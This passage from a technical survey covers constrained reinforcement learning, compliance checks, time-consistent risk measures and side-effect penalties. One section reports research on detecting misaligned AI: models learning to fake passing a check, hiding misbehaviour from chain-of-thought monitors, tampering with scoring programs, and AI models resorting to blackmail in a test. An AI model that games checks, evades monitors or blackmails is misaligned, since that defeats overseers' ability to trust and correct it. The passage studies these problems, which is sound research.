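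How hard it is to rule out an action depends on why it is unsafe. If its cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, ruling it out takes on the order of $1/0.1^2 = 100$ tries. If it is harmless in itself but leads 1% of the time to a state whose only action exceeds the limit by 0.1, ruling it out takes on the order of 10,000. But removing unsafe actions can also make the rewards of the remaining policies less variable and so easier to learn. The paper proves that both the variability of reward among safe policies and the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions unavoidably contribute to regret.

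In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study tasks that never restart. A changing multiplier changes the reward the program is trying to maximise, which made it hard to prove a $\sqrt T$ bound for efficient algorithms. They instead add the accumulated violation to the state. The reward is then a fixed function of the enlarged state, and it includes a penalty for further violation that rises with the accumulated total up to a maximum. This is a weak bound because past caution can still offset later violations.

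The entropic result is the only one in the table for a constraint on risk rather than expected cost. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, show that the best policy may depend on what has already happened in the episode, so they give the learner a running budget as part of its state. The best Lagrangian bound may also differ from the best permitted reward, which invalidates the usual proof, and they cap the multiplier to keep regret and violation under control. Halving the average bound takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound also contains the factor

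$$\frac{e^{\beta H}-1}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of caution. For 10 steps this is about 17 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 1$. They leave open when their assumption about the optimal policy holds. (The regret of learning under static and nested risk measures raises further questions, which depend on time consistency.)

### The reward cost of a check's margin

Regret per episode can shrink towards zero as learning continues, but the loss from a compliance check stays the same while the policy is in use, unless the developer tests again with more data.

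Suppose the robot must pass a test of 1,000 deliveries based on Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence. The required margin is $4\sqrt{\ln 20/2{,}000} \approx 0.155$, so the average cost in the test must be at most 0.845. The robot's expected reward is 6 plus its expected cost, so a policy with an expected cost of 0.845 earns 6.845, 0.155 less than the best permitted policy.

That policy would fail about half the time, because its test average is as likely to fall above the pass mark as below it. To pass 95% of the time, the robot needs a true cost of about 0.76, and the loss rises to 0.24 per delivery. Both figures shrink roughly with the square root of the number of tests:

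| Test deliveries | Margin in the check | Reward lost per delivery to pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Using a t-test instead brings the loss for 1,000 deliveries down from 0.24 to about 0.17.

The best target also depends on what happens after a failure. If a robot that fails the 1,000-delivery Hoeffding test has to take the slow route from then on, a policy with true cost $c$ earns $6 + c$ if it passes and 6 if it fails. The average is $6 + c\,\mathbb{P}(\text{pass})$, which is highest when $c$ is about 0.75. At that cost, the robot passes 97% of the time and averages 6.73. Aiming for 0.845 would average only about 6.4.

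In general, a small margin $\Delta$ costs about $\lambda\Delta$ per episode, where $\lambda$ is the critical multiplier (1 for the robot). Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound that does not require knowing the multiplier. They use it to price the stricter limit in their training algorithm, but it applies equally to a check. Take the best permitted policy and switch to the safest policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the safest policy's slack. This lowers the expected cost by at least $\Delta$. If each of the $H$ steps has a reward between 0 and 1, it lowers the expected reward by at most

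$$\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,H .$$

A margin therefore adds little regret when some policy has a cost far below the limit, and much more when even the safest policy is close to it. If the slow route had a cost of 0.8 instead of 0, the slack would be 0.2, and a margin of 0.155 would use up more than three quarters of it. With only 100 test deliveries, the margin would be 0.49, and a policy could pass only by luck, even though several would meet the requirement.

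## Whether a check can replace a training constraint

A developer who will test the finished policy anyway could leave the requirement out of training altogether. They would train ordinary policies for reward, test each one, and keep the first that passes. This avoids both the work of writing a cost function and the instability of constrained training. It depends on three premises:

1. People can recognise compliance even where they cannot write it as a training signal.
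2. Ordinary training produces some policies that comply.
3. Choosing among finished policies does not teach them to pass without complying.

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the case with an example about AI systems that may have the wrong goals. Suppose that 10% of training runs produce a compliant policy, and that a check passes 90% of compliant policies and 10% of the others. Out of 100 runs, nine compliant and nine non-compliant policies pass. A policy that passes therefore has a 50% chance of complying, and the developer needs five or six runs on average to get one that passes.

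### Objections to checking alone

Requirements about intent are hard to write into a cost and hard to check. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on tools that flag misbehaviour by AI agents, points out that a wrong answer may be a deception or just a mistake. Intent is clearer in other cases, such as when an agent tampers with the program that scores its work and can later report that this was against the rules.

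If people can recognise compliance, a program can learn a cost from their labels and use it to constrain training, so they may not need to rely on a check alone. *TraCeS* (2025) learned a cost from labels for whole episodes, and in its simulated tasks the trained policies settled below the true cost limit. But a learned cost contains errors that training can exploit. A check based on fresh human judgements doesn't share those errors, so it is useful even when training can be constrained.

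Ordinary training may also produce no compliant policies. The delivery robot gets more reward on the fast route, so a thousand successful training runs would all produce policies that always take it. Selecting among trained policies helps only when some comply by chance, which won't happen if violations consistently earn more reward.

Even if compliant policies exist, they may be rare. If 1% of policies comply and compliant ones are only twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of compliance to 2%. Adding independent checks would help. In the first example, a second check of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but the developer would need about 11 runs to get a policy that passes both.

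Training runs also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the developer's training methods work or that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until a policy passes the check gets a compliant one only 35% of the time. If no method works, the policy that eventually passes is always non-compliant.

The premise about teaching is the strongest of the three, because rejecting a policy does not change it. The essay compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, and mostly finds real French speakers. The other announces the phrase and the prize in advance, so people look up the translation.

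Developers choose their next training method based on what failed, rather than at random, so some information about the check reaches training. The essay accepts this but argues that overfitting to data used only for choosing between models is far less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

### Feeding the verdict back into training

Training against the check changes both the share of policies that comply and the check's ability to tell them from the rest. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, combines the two effects with Bayes' rule:

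$$\frac{P(\text{complies}\mid\text{passes})}{P(\text{violates}\mid\text{passes})} = \frac{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{complies})}{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{violates})}\times\frac{P(\text{complies})}{P(\text{violates})}.$$

The first factor on the right is the quality of the check, and the second is the odds of compliance before testing. The table shows how they can trade off, with illustrative figures in the last row:

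| Use of the check | Policies that comply | Compliant policies that pass | Other policies that pass | Passing policies that comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| In training, teaches only how to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| In training, also teaches compliance | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

According to the essay, the second row is the likely outcome, because a small change to a non-compliant policy may be enough to make it pass. In the third row, the check is useless as a test, but the developer is better off than with selection alone and needs only one run. This matters when developers cannot afford to discard many runs.

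According to the reply, the effect of rewarding a model for passing a check depends partly on when in training this happens. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a pass, so the reward could shape its lasting behaviour. A more capable model may learn to fake a pass instead. The reply also suggests using a good check on throwaway runs to find out which training methods work, which is more efficient than repeatedly drawing methods at random.

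Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, offers some evidence from a test in which AI models sometimes resorted to blackmail. Training on very similar prompts reduced the blackmail but did not improve results on a separate assessment. Training on documents about the principles meant to guide the model, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved results even on tests that looked very different.

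Developers face the same choice with checks that read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers generally avoid training this reasoning to look good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more favourable to training on signs of good behaviour, but acknowledges that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Developers can also train on such a check by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents.

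A developer can train on some requirements and keep others for the check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out how to test whether success on the first group extends to the second. They fix the policy before testing, then draw new requirements at random from the population that the developer cares about. Their measure is the average squared amount by which the policy exceeds a requirement's limit, with losses between 0 and 1. To estimate the difference between new and trained requirements to within $\epsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, their simplest method needs

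$$N = \left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

new requirements. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, that is 3,506. Even this is not very precise, since a policy that exceeds every limit by 0.3 scores only 0.09. A simpler question needs far fewer. If testers can judge each requirement without error, 59 new requirements with no failures show at 95% confidence that the policy breaks fewer than 5% of them.

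### Penalties and selection in the volatility study

*Law-Strength Frontiers and a No-Free-Lunch Result for Law-Seeking Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2025) compared penalties with selection in simulated options trading. Option prices imply forecasts of how much an asset's price will move. The forecasts for different strike prices and expiry dates must be consistent with each other, or traders could make riskless profits.

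Zhang generated data that always obeyed these rules and trained a neural network to predict the next set of forecasts. The network's predictions sometimes broke the rules, so a policy trained in this simulation could learn to profit from impossible prices. The penalty measures how far the predictions are from the nearest set of forecasts that obeys the rules.

Zhang trained one group of policies on profit minus the penalty, with four different weights. For the selection method, Zhang trained a policy on profit alone, saved versions during training, and chose the one that scored best on the rules without losing too much profit.

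| Strategy | Average profit per step | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never trade | 0.0191 | 0.0055 |
| Follow the trend in volatility | 0.0146 | 0.0053 |
| Trained on profit alone | −0.0022 | 0.0070 |
| Trained with a penalty | −0.0204 to −0.0092 | 0.0037 to 0.0065 |
| Trained on profit, then selected | −0.0223 | 0.0079 |

The penalised policies gave up profit, but three of the four had lower penalties than any simple strategy. Zhang's conclusion that simple strategies beat every learned policy overall is therefore too strong, though the simple strategies earned much more. The selected policy was the worst on both profit and penalties.

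This is weak evidence against selection, because each setting had only one training run. The selected policy had lower profit and a higher penalty than the ordinary policy trained on profit alone. If that policy had been a candidate, the selection rule should have ranked it higher, so the result may reflect a bad run. Penalised training varied too, and another penalised run in the paper also ended with a penalty of 0.0079.

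Every learned policy lost money, while a strategy that never trades made a profit, so training failed even at its own objective. Zhang proves that a policy can earn more than the best rule-following strategies only by exploiting the network's errors. The experiment does not test this result, because no learned policy earned more than those strategies. The penalty is also a poor measure of conduct, since a strategy that never trades still receives a penalty of 0.0055.

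Zhang also reports an index of how much rule-breaking worsens after a market shock. The index is 0 for never trading and 1.27 for the policy trained on profit alone, but the reported penalty rose by 0.00022 for both. The index is therefore weak evidence of which strategy is more robust.

### The investment-mandate study

In *Internalizing Investment Mandates*, Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues (2026) used real prices for ten exchange-traded funds. Their mandate had six rules, with limits that depended on the state of the market. For example, shares could make up at most 80% of the portfolio in a rising market but only 30% in a crisis. A statistical model estimated the current state. The researchers trained policies on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on data from 2021 to May 2026, with five training runs for each method.

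One method was an ordinary reward penalty with a fixed weight. The new method instead added a safety term to the training loss. At each step it drew eight portfolios $w_k$ from the policy, gave each a smooth score between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfied all the rules, and computed

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\text{score}(w_k)\right).$$

Because the score is a known function of the portfolio, training can calculate how to change the portfolio to satisfy the rules. With a reward penalty, the policy has to learn this from the results of trades.

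| Strategy | Days in violation | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on return alone | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| Same, with market state as input | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Reward penalty | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Safety term | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights in all ten funds | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
| Fixed rule, projected | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by its volatility, so higher is better. No safety layer corrected the learned policies' actions, so the 4.8% comes from the trained policy alone. The table reports only one weight for the reward penalty, and a larger weight might have reduced violations further.

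Compared with training on return alone, adding the safety term eliminated most of the return but reduced the average loss on the worst 5% of days from 3.08% to 1.67%. Results also varied much less between training runs.

The mandate explains only part of the lost return. The fixed rule started from equal weights and moved them into the permitted range for the current market state. It never broke the mandate and had a higher Sharpe ratio than every constrained learner. It also earned 18 percentage points more than the policy with the safety term, so at least that much of the shortfall came from learning rather than from the mandate. All these returns are before transaction costs.

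Yıldız and colleagues did not test selection, but the unconstrained learners broke the mandate so often that there would have been almost nothing to select. A strict check would also reject the policy with the safety term, which broke the mandate for 4.8% of the test period, or about 65 trading days. The researchers say live trading would still need a layer that blocks violations, though it would have to intervene less often with this policy.

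They also found that a policy can comply perfectly while barely responding to the market, which a compliance check alone would not reveal. When they relaxed the rules until one portfolio could satisfy them in every market state, violations fell to zero, but the policy kept only 7% of its original adjustment between states.

### Filters in tutoring and robotics

Outside finance, the closest comparisons test a training constraint against a filter that changes a finished policy's actions, rather than against choosing between policies. In one simulation in *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a tutoring program had five steps to teach a student. At each step it could earn a reward of 0.6 by teaching a concept or 1 by offering something engaging that taught nothing.

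The unconstrained tutor chose the empty activity 93% of the time and earned 4.77. With a filter, it never chose that activity and earned 2.94. A tutor trained with constraints earned 3.54 but still chose the empty activity 30% of the time. Olukola and Rahimi treat the difference in reward as a loss caused by filtering. But with their discounting, a tutor that always teaches can earn at most 2.94, so all of the constrained tutor's extra reward came from empty activities.

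Students learned less with the filtered tutor than with the constrained one, probably because the filtered policy had never learned which concepts to teach. The reported figures imply that they made progress in about 1.3 of the five steps with the filtered tutor and 2.3 with the constrained one, with later steps counting slightly less.

A policy can learn to work with a filter if it is trained with the filter active. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this need not lower the best achievable performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained and operated with the same filter, so they could learn to avoid actions that it would override. But the policy may then depend on the filter. In *CBF-RL*'s (2025) simulated navigation tests, a policy trained only with a filter performed much worse when the filter was removed, while one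 whose reward also encouraged safety could still reach its goal.

### When to use each approach

Checking alone is the better choice when people can recognise compliance but have no reliable cost function, a fair share of ordinary policies comply, and failed runs waste few resources. The developer should limit the number of attempts in advance, because a long series of failures suggests that none of the available methods work.

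A training constraint is the better choice when violations increase reward, as they do for the delivery robot, or when the developer can do only one or two runs. Used without a check, it is suitable only if occasional violations are tolerable. If the rule is explicit and applies to each action separately, as in the investment mandate, a projection or filter gives a stronger guarantee than either a training constraint or a check, as long as a permitted action always exists.

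For serious risks, a constraint and a check work best together. The constraint raises the share of compliant policies, and the check catches many of the remaining failures. They should use different requirements, or at least separate human judgements, because a policy that exploits an error in the training constraint will also pass a check with the same error. The developer should keep using a fallback policy already known to comply if compliant policies are rare, the check is weak and no usable constraint exists.

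## Whether a plan that complies today complies tomorrow

A compliance check usually takes place once, before anyone uses the policy, but it may be repeated during a long task. The operator of a delivery robot may check halfway through a trip whether the rest of the plan still keeps risk within the limit, or the robot may replan using what it has learned on the way. The result can change even if the model was exact and the plan allowed for everything that happened.

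When a plan that complies today still complies tomorrow, researchers usually call this *time consistency*. They apply the term to risk measures, policies and optimisation problems, and one of these can be consistent when another is not.

### Three properties with one name

A *time-consistent risk measure* never ranks a plan as riskier today if it is sure to rank it as no riskier tomorrow. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, define this for a family of measures $\rho_k$, one for each time $k$, which score the losses still to come. Take two sequences of losses, $Z$ and $W$, that are identical from time $l$ until a later time $k$. If

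$$\rho_k(Z_k,\dots,Z_N) \le \rho_k(W_k,\dots,W_N)$$

in every state that could arise at time $k$, then $\rho_l(Z_l,\dots,Z_N) \le \rho_l(W_l,\dots,W_N)$ must hold as well.

CVaR, applied at each time to the total loss still to come, fails this test. Suppose a robot delivers to a quiet district or a crowded one with equal probability. In the quiet district it always loses 10. In the crowded one it loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The CVaR, taken here as the average loss over the worst half of cases, is 10 in either district. At the depot, before the district is known, the worst half of all deliveries includes every loss of 20, so the CVaR is 12.5. Under a limit of 10, the plan fails at the depot although it would pass in either district. Chow and Pavone (2015) give a similar example in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*.

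A policy is *time-consistent* if its remaining part is still optimal at every later stage, given what has happened so far. Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that whether a policy is time-consistent depends on the risk measures used to evaluate the later stages, which also have to be chosen.

Time consistency is a property of an optimisation problem rather than of a particular policy that solves it. In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2012) consider a decision maker who solves a problem of the same form at every step. The problem is *time-consistent* if any policy that is optimal from one state is also optimal, and therefore permitted, from every state it can reach next. They require this to hold for all rewards and probabilities, because people often choose the form of a constraint before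 estimating them.

### The traveller who keeps re-solving

Osogami and Morimura show that a problem can be inconsistent even when every risk measure in it is consistent. A traveller goes from A to C through B or B′, and learns whether traffic is normal or busy only on reaching one of them. The times are in minutes:

| Road | Normal traffic (80%) | Busy traffic (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 |
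| A to B′ | 10 | 10 |
| B′ to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
| B′ to C | 60 | 70 (80% of the time) or 150 (20%) |

The traveller wants the shortest expected time, subject to an entropic risk of at most 130 minutes with $\beta = 0.1$. Both the expectation and the entropic measure are time consistent. There are five possible plans:

| Plan | Expected time | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | 72.0 | 104.0 |
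| To B′, then straight to C | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| To B′, then through B | 77.0 | 109.0 |
| To B′, then through B if normal, straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 |
| To B′, then straight to C if normal, through B if busy | 81.0 | 109.1 |

All five are within the limit, and the fourth is the quickest on average, so the traveller drives to B′. Suppose the traffic there is busy. The plan is to go straight to C, but the entropic risk of the whole trip is now 143.9, because the chance of a 150-minute road has risen from 4% to 20%. That exceeds the limit, so the only permitted choice is the detour through B, for a total of 125 minutes. The plan already used the detour in normal traffic. A traveller who solves the problem again at B′ therefore always ends up on the route A–B′–B–C, which takes 65 or 125 minutes. Driving directly to B would have taken 60 or 120.

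The harm from this depends on how the traveller treats later decisions. A traveller who *pre-commits* chooses the plan at A and keeps to it, with an expected time of 71.2 minutes. A *naive* traveller solves the problem again at each stop, always expecting to follow the latest plan, and averages 77 minutes. A *sophisticated* traveller predicts that going to B′ would lead to taking the detour in any traffic, so goes through B and averages 72 minutes.

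Pre-commitment gives the best average, but it means driving on in busy traffic at a risk of 143.9. That is reasonable if the limit is meant to control risk over many departures, but not if it is meant to guarantee a passenger acceptable risk at every moment of the trip.

Osogami and Morimura call time consistency a minimal requirement for rational decisions, and warn that a consistent trader could take unlimited money from an inconsistent one. They quote the example of a woman who sells her winter coat cheaply every spring, when winter seems far away, and buys it back at a high price every autumn. The warning holds for naive decision makers, but someone who foresees in spring what she will pay in autumn has no reason to sell.

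The problem in the travel example also arises when the limit is on variance instead of the entropic measure. *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* (Osogami and Morimura, 2015) limits the variance of travel time to 360. The same plan is optimal, with a variance of 358.5. In busy traffic the road straight to C has a variance of 1,024 (the report prints 1,124), so the naive traveller, who enforces the limit at every stop, again takes the detour. Measured from A, that route has a variance of 576, which exceeds the limit.

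The same reversal occurs when CVaR is the objective and there is no constraint. If the traveller minimises the average over the worst fifth of cases, the best plans from A go to B′ and then, if traffic is busy, straight to C, for a CVaR of 96 minutes. Once the traveller knows that traffic is busy, the detour becomes the better choice, because it takes 125 minutes in total, while the worst fifth of trips on the direct road take 160.

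Following the original plan can also be a mistake. Chow and Pavone describe a task whose first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and whose second stage normally costs 10. The total is therefore 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Under any tighter limit on variance, the optimal plan is to deliberately incur an extra cost of 10 if the first stage cost 0, so that the total is always 20. But once the first stage has cost 0, nobody would have a reason to incur the extra cost.

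### Conditions for a consistent problem

Osogami and Morimura prove that two conditions together are enough. The condition on the constraint is that any policy satisfying it now will also satisfy it in every state that can follow. A rule that the loss may never exceed $d$ meets this condition, because the largest possible loss cannot rise as possibilities are ruled out. Limits on expected cost, variance, CVaR or entropic risk do not meet it.

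The condition on the objective is *optimality-consistency*. If one plan will be at least as good as another in every next state, and strictly better in some, it must already be strictly better in at least one possible current state. Expected value and the entropic measure satisfy this, but the worst case does not. For example, if a task has a bad branch that always costs 10 and a good branch that offers a choice between costs of 2 and 5, the worst case is 10 whichever option the plan chooses. A plan that chooses 5 is therefore optimal at the start but not once the task enters the good branch. A nested CVaR fails in the same way, but putting any positive weight on the mean at each step fixes this.

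The condition on the constraint is necessary only if the constraint must be consistent with every possible objective, and the condition on the objective is necessary only if the objective must be consistent with every constraint. A particular pair can be consistent without meeting these conditions, for instance when the limit is so loose that it never affects a decision.

A designer can repair an inconsistent constraint by imposing the limit in every later state as well as at the start. In the travel example with the entropic limit, this rules out the 71.2-minute plan and leaves the route through B, which the sophisticated traveller also chooses. The repair can also rule out every plan, as it does with the variance limit, because both plans that comply at A break that limit in busy traffic.

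Consistency also makes a problem easier to solve. If the best plan for today contains the best plan for every situation that could arise tomorrow, a program can work backwards from the end, solving each stage once. This method, dynamic programming, relies on *Bellman's principle* that an optimal policy is optimal from every state it can reach.

### Haviv's example: a limit used up elsewhere

Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that a CMDP can have a single optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The process runs forever, and the limit says that the expected share of time in bad states must be at most 12.5%. From the start, chance leads with equal probability to one of two places:

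- a region with no reward and no decisions, where the process spends 20% of its time in bad states;
- a state $y$, where the agent chooses between action $a$, which earns 10 per step, and action $b$, which earns 20 per step and spends 10% of the time in bad states.

If the agent plans to take $b$, the expected share of bad time is $0.5 \times 20\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 15\%$, which exceeds the limit, so the optimal policy takes $a$. But if the agent starts at $y$, taking $b$ gives a 10% share of bad time, which is within the limit, and earns twice as much as $a$.

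Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit on the way. If the process reaches $y$ with probability $p$ and its expected cost everywhere else is $C$, the limit that applies at $y$ is

$$d_y = \frac{d - (1-p)\,C}{p}.$$

Here that is $(12.5\% - 0.5 \times 20\%)/0.5 = 5\%$. A limit of 5% rules out action $b$ at $y$, and the original policy is optimal there too.

Chong and colleagues describe the difference as allowance that the process has "spent" in going from the start to $y$. The word is a little misleading because an agent at $y$ has incurred no cost, unlike a robot that has used up part of its cost budget by driving down a busy street. The agent's limit is tighter because of costs in a region that it now knows it will never enter. Under a principle of Shapiro's that Chong and colleagues quote, decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer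 happen.

The leftover limit can also become too loose to rule anything out. In another of their examples, a person wants the expected share of time they spend broke to be at most 30%. Under the best permitted plan, they expect to be broke 20% of the time if they don't win the lottery. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the formula gives a limit after a win of $(0.3 - 0.99 \times 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2$, or 1,020% of their time. The optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because a win is so unlikely that going broke after one barely affects the average.

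Haviv's remedy was a *sample-path* constraint, which requires the limit to hold with probability one, not just on average across runs. It stops lottery winners from squandering their winnings, and it satisfies Osogami and Morimura's condition. But no policy satisfies the constraint in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs end in the region with a 20% share whatever the agent does.

Chong and colleagues therefore propose to limit only what a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, this removes the limit for the region that the agent cannot avoid and keeps the 12.5% limit for the others. Action $b$ is then optimal both from the start and at $y$, but the overall expected share rises to 15%. This approach suits a rule about how an agent should behave, but not a cap on the total harm from any cause that a regulator or a neighbourhood will accept.

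### Carrying the remaining budget

The adjusted limit becomes a general method if the program treats it as part of the state. In the method of Chow and Pavone, the program knows its situation $s$ and its remaining risk budget $b$. At each step it chooses an action and also assigns a budget $b'(s')$ to every state that could come next. Written for rewards, the best achievable value satisfies

$$V_k(s,b) = \max_{a,\,b'}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{k+1}\big(s', b'(s')\big)\Big\}$$

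$$\text{subject to}\quad c(s,a) + \rho_k\big(b'(s')\big) \le b .$$

Under this condition, the current cost plus the risk of the budgets passed to the next states must not exceed the current budget. No state may receive a budget smaller than the lowest risk achievable from that state. When $\rho_k$ is the expectation, the budgets only have to meet the limit on average, much as a probabilistic shield divides its risk allowance among the next states.

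In the travel example, the traveller starts with a budget of 130 for the whole trip. The plan needs only 65 if traffic is normal. The largest budget $b$ that this leaves for busy traffic solves

$$10\,\log\!\left(0.8\,e^{6.5} + 0.2\,e^{b/10}\right) = 130,$$

which gives about 146. The road straight to C has a risk of 143.9, so it is still permitted and still the best choice. A traveller who solves the problem again with this budget never departs from the original plan.

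This makes it possible to check pre-commitment, but the disagreement behind it remains. An inspector who applied the original limit of 130 at B′ would still reject the plan, so the inspector needs to know that the budget for busy traffic is 146. That figure would also have to be recorded before departure, since otherwise the operator could excuse any later risk by making up a generous budget afterwards. The method also doesn't make the budgets sensible. If the limit were on expected time spent broke, lottery winners would still get the same useless allowance.

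The budget also adds computation, because it is a continuous number and the program has to choose a new one for each possible next state at every step.

### Nested risk measures

Chow and Pavone use nested measures for $\rho$, which apply a risk measure at each step to the risk that remains. Any nesting of coherent one-step measures is time consistent, and they cite a proof that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this form. In the two-district example, a nested average over the worst half gives 10 in each district and therefore 10 at the depot, which removes the contradiction.

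To keep the calculation manageable, they also require each one-step measure to depend only on the current state and the probabilities of each possible next state. Otherwise the program might need the entire history to evaluate future risk.

Nesting the risk measure does not make a fixed limit consistent. The entropic measure equals its nested version: applying it step by step gives the same number as applying it once to the total. Yet the reversal at B′ still occurred, because the limit stayed at 130 when the traffic became known. A consistent constraint of this kind needs the carried budget as well as the nested measure.

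Nested measures are also hard to explain. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) say this limits the practical use of such measures, and they prefer a static measure because it directly measures how good the outcome is in the worst cases. A measure that is both static and nested would be convenient, but few exist. Shapiro and Li report that among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, only the expectation and the worst case can be split into steps of the same kind. The entropic measure can also be split this way, but it is not coherent.

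Some learning programs apply one fixed CVaR at every decision to the distribution of all future rewards. Moghimi and Ku note that the resulting policies are optimal for neither the static nor the nested measure.

### Why splitting static CVaR into steps can fail

Static CVaR can still be computed in steps if the tail fraction is allowed to change. In one of Moghimi and Ku's examples, the tail is the 40% of episodes with the lowest rewards. The process moves to one state with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4. The tail contains the worst 50% of episodes that pass through the first state and the worst 25% of those that pass through the second. Weighted by the probabilities of the two states, these fractions average to the original 40%, since $0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 25\% = 40\%$.

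The dual decomposition of static CVaR can evaluate a fixed policy, but it can fail when used to find the best one. An algorithm from 2015 used it for that purpose by letting the action depend on the state and the current tail fraction. Much later work built on this algorithm before a counterexample appeared in 2023. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why the approach fails.

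The stepwise calculation searches for the division of the tail among next states that gives the lowest average reward. But if the action depends on the tail fraction, changing the division also changes what the policy does, so the search can miss the division that describes the real worst cases.

Suppose a robot reaches a fork in half of its episodes and earns 10 in the others. At the fork, a safe action earns 4, and a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise. The policy is to gamble if the tail fraction at the fork is above one half, and to play safe if it is one half or less. The calculation for the worst half of episodes considers these divisions, among others:

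| Where the worst half comes from | Tail fraction at the fork | Action at the fork | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally from both branches | One half | Safe | $(4 + 10)/2 = 7$ |
| Entirely from the fork | One | Gamble | $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ |

No other division gives less than 7, so the calculated CVaR is 7. In use, the robot starts from the equal division, arrives at the fork with a tail fraction of one half, and plays safe. It then earns 4 in every episode that reaches the fork, and those episodes are the worst half, so the true CVaR is 4. The calculation misses this because it never combines the safe action with a tail that comes entirely from the fork. A robot that always gambles has a stepwise value of 7 and a true CVaR of 7, so the calculation gives the better policy and the worse one the same value.

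Godbout and Durand prove that the stepwise value is never below the true CVaR of rewards, so its errors always make a policy look safer than it is. They also prove that no algorithm can produce a single such policy that is optimal for every initial tail fraction. In the 2023 counterexample, the optimal plans for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of episodes all reach the same state with a tail fraction of one half, but each requires a different action there.

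One recommendation is to train a separate policy for each level of caution. A reliable way to do this is to fix the threshold and include the running total in the state, as in training with CVaR constraints. The plan then stays optimal at every later step as long as nobody changes the threshold along the way, so this is another form of pre-commitment.

### Penalties that reward self-restriction

Time inconsistency also affects penalties for side effects, which designers use when they cannot list the harms to avoid. One type of penalty is based on how much an action changes the agent's ability to reach some unrelated goal, compared with doing nothing. A large change counts as a side effect, even if the agent never pursues that goal.

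An agent with such a penalty may give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Suppose its ability to press a red button is $0.9^n$ when the button is $n$ steps away. The agent's route to its real goal starts 7 steps from the button, passes within 1 step and ends 7 steps away again. Its ability rises from 0.48 to 0.90 and falls back, for a total penalty of about 0.84. If the agent could first disable, for the next 50 steps, the one movement needed to reach the button, its ability would drop almost to zero, for a penalty of about 0.47. It could then walk past the button without any further change in ability. The agent would give up as much as 0.37 in reward to do this.

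The agent had no reason to press the button. It restricts itself only because the penalty depends on what it *could* do. If the penalty depended only on the states of the world, and not on the best the agent could achieve from them, it would be an ordinary reward and the agent would have no incentive to restrict itself.

This diagnosis depends on how the designer describes the disabled movement. If the designer described it as a feature of the state instead of a shorter list of actions, the agent would count as time consistent, even though its behaviour would be exactly the same. It would no longer be changing its own options, only entering a state where one of them does nothing.

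### How little consistency settles

If relabelling can make an agent consistent, the choice of risk measure can do so too. Shapiro and Li start from a given policy and build risk measures under which it is time consistent. Their assumption is that no other policy is uniformly better, in the sense that for every alternative and every state, there is some chance that the given policy's next cost will be no higher than the alternative's. The measure they construct for state $s$ is

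$$\tilde\rho_s(Z) = \sup_{\pi}\ \rho_{C(\pi,s)}\big(Z - \bar Z\big),$$

where $\bar Z$ is the given policy's next cost, $C(\pi,s)$ is a set of next states in which that cost is no higher than the cost of $\pi$, and $\rho_C$ is an ordinary risk measure that ignores everything outside $C$. The given policy always scores 0. Every alternative scores 0 or more, because the measure includes a comparison restricted to the cases where the alternative does no better. The given policy is therefore optimal at every stage.

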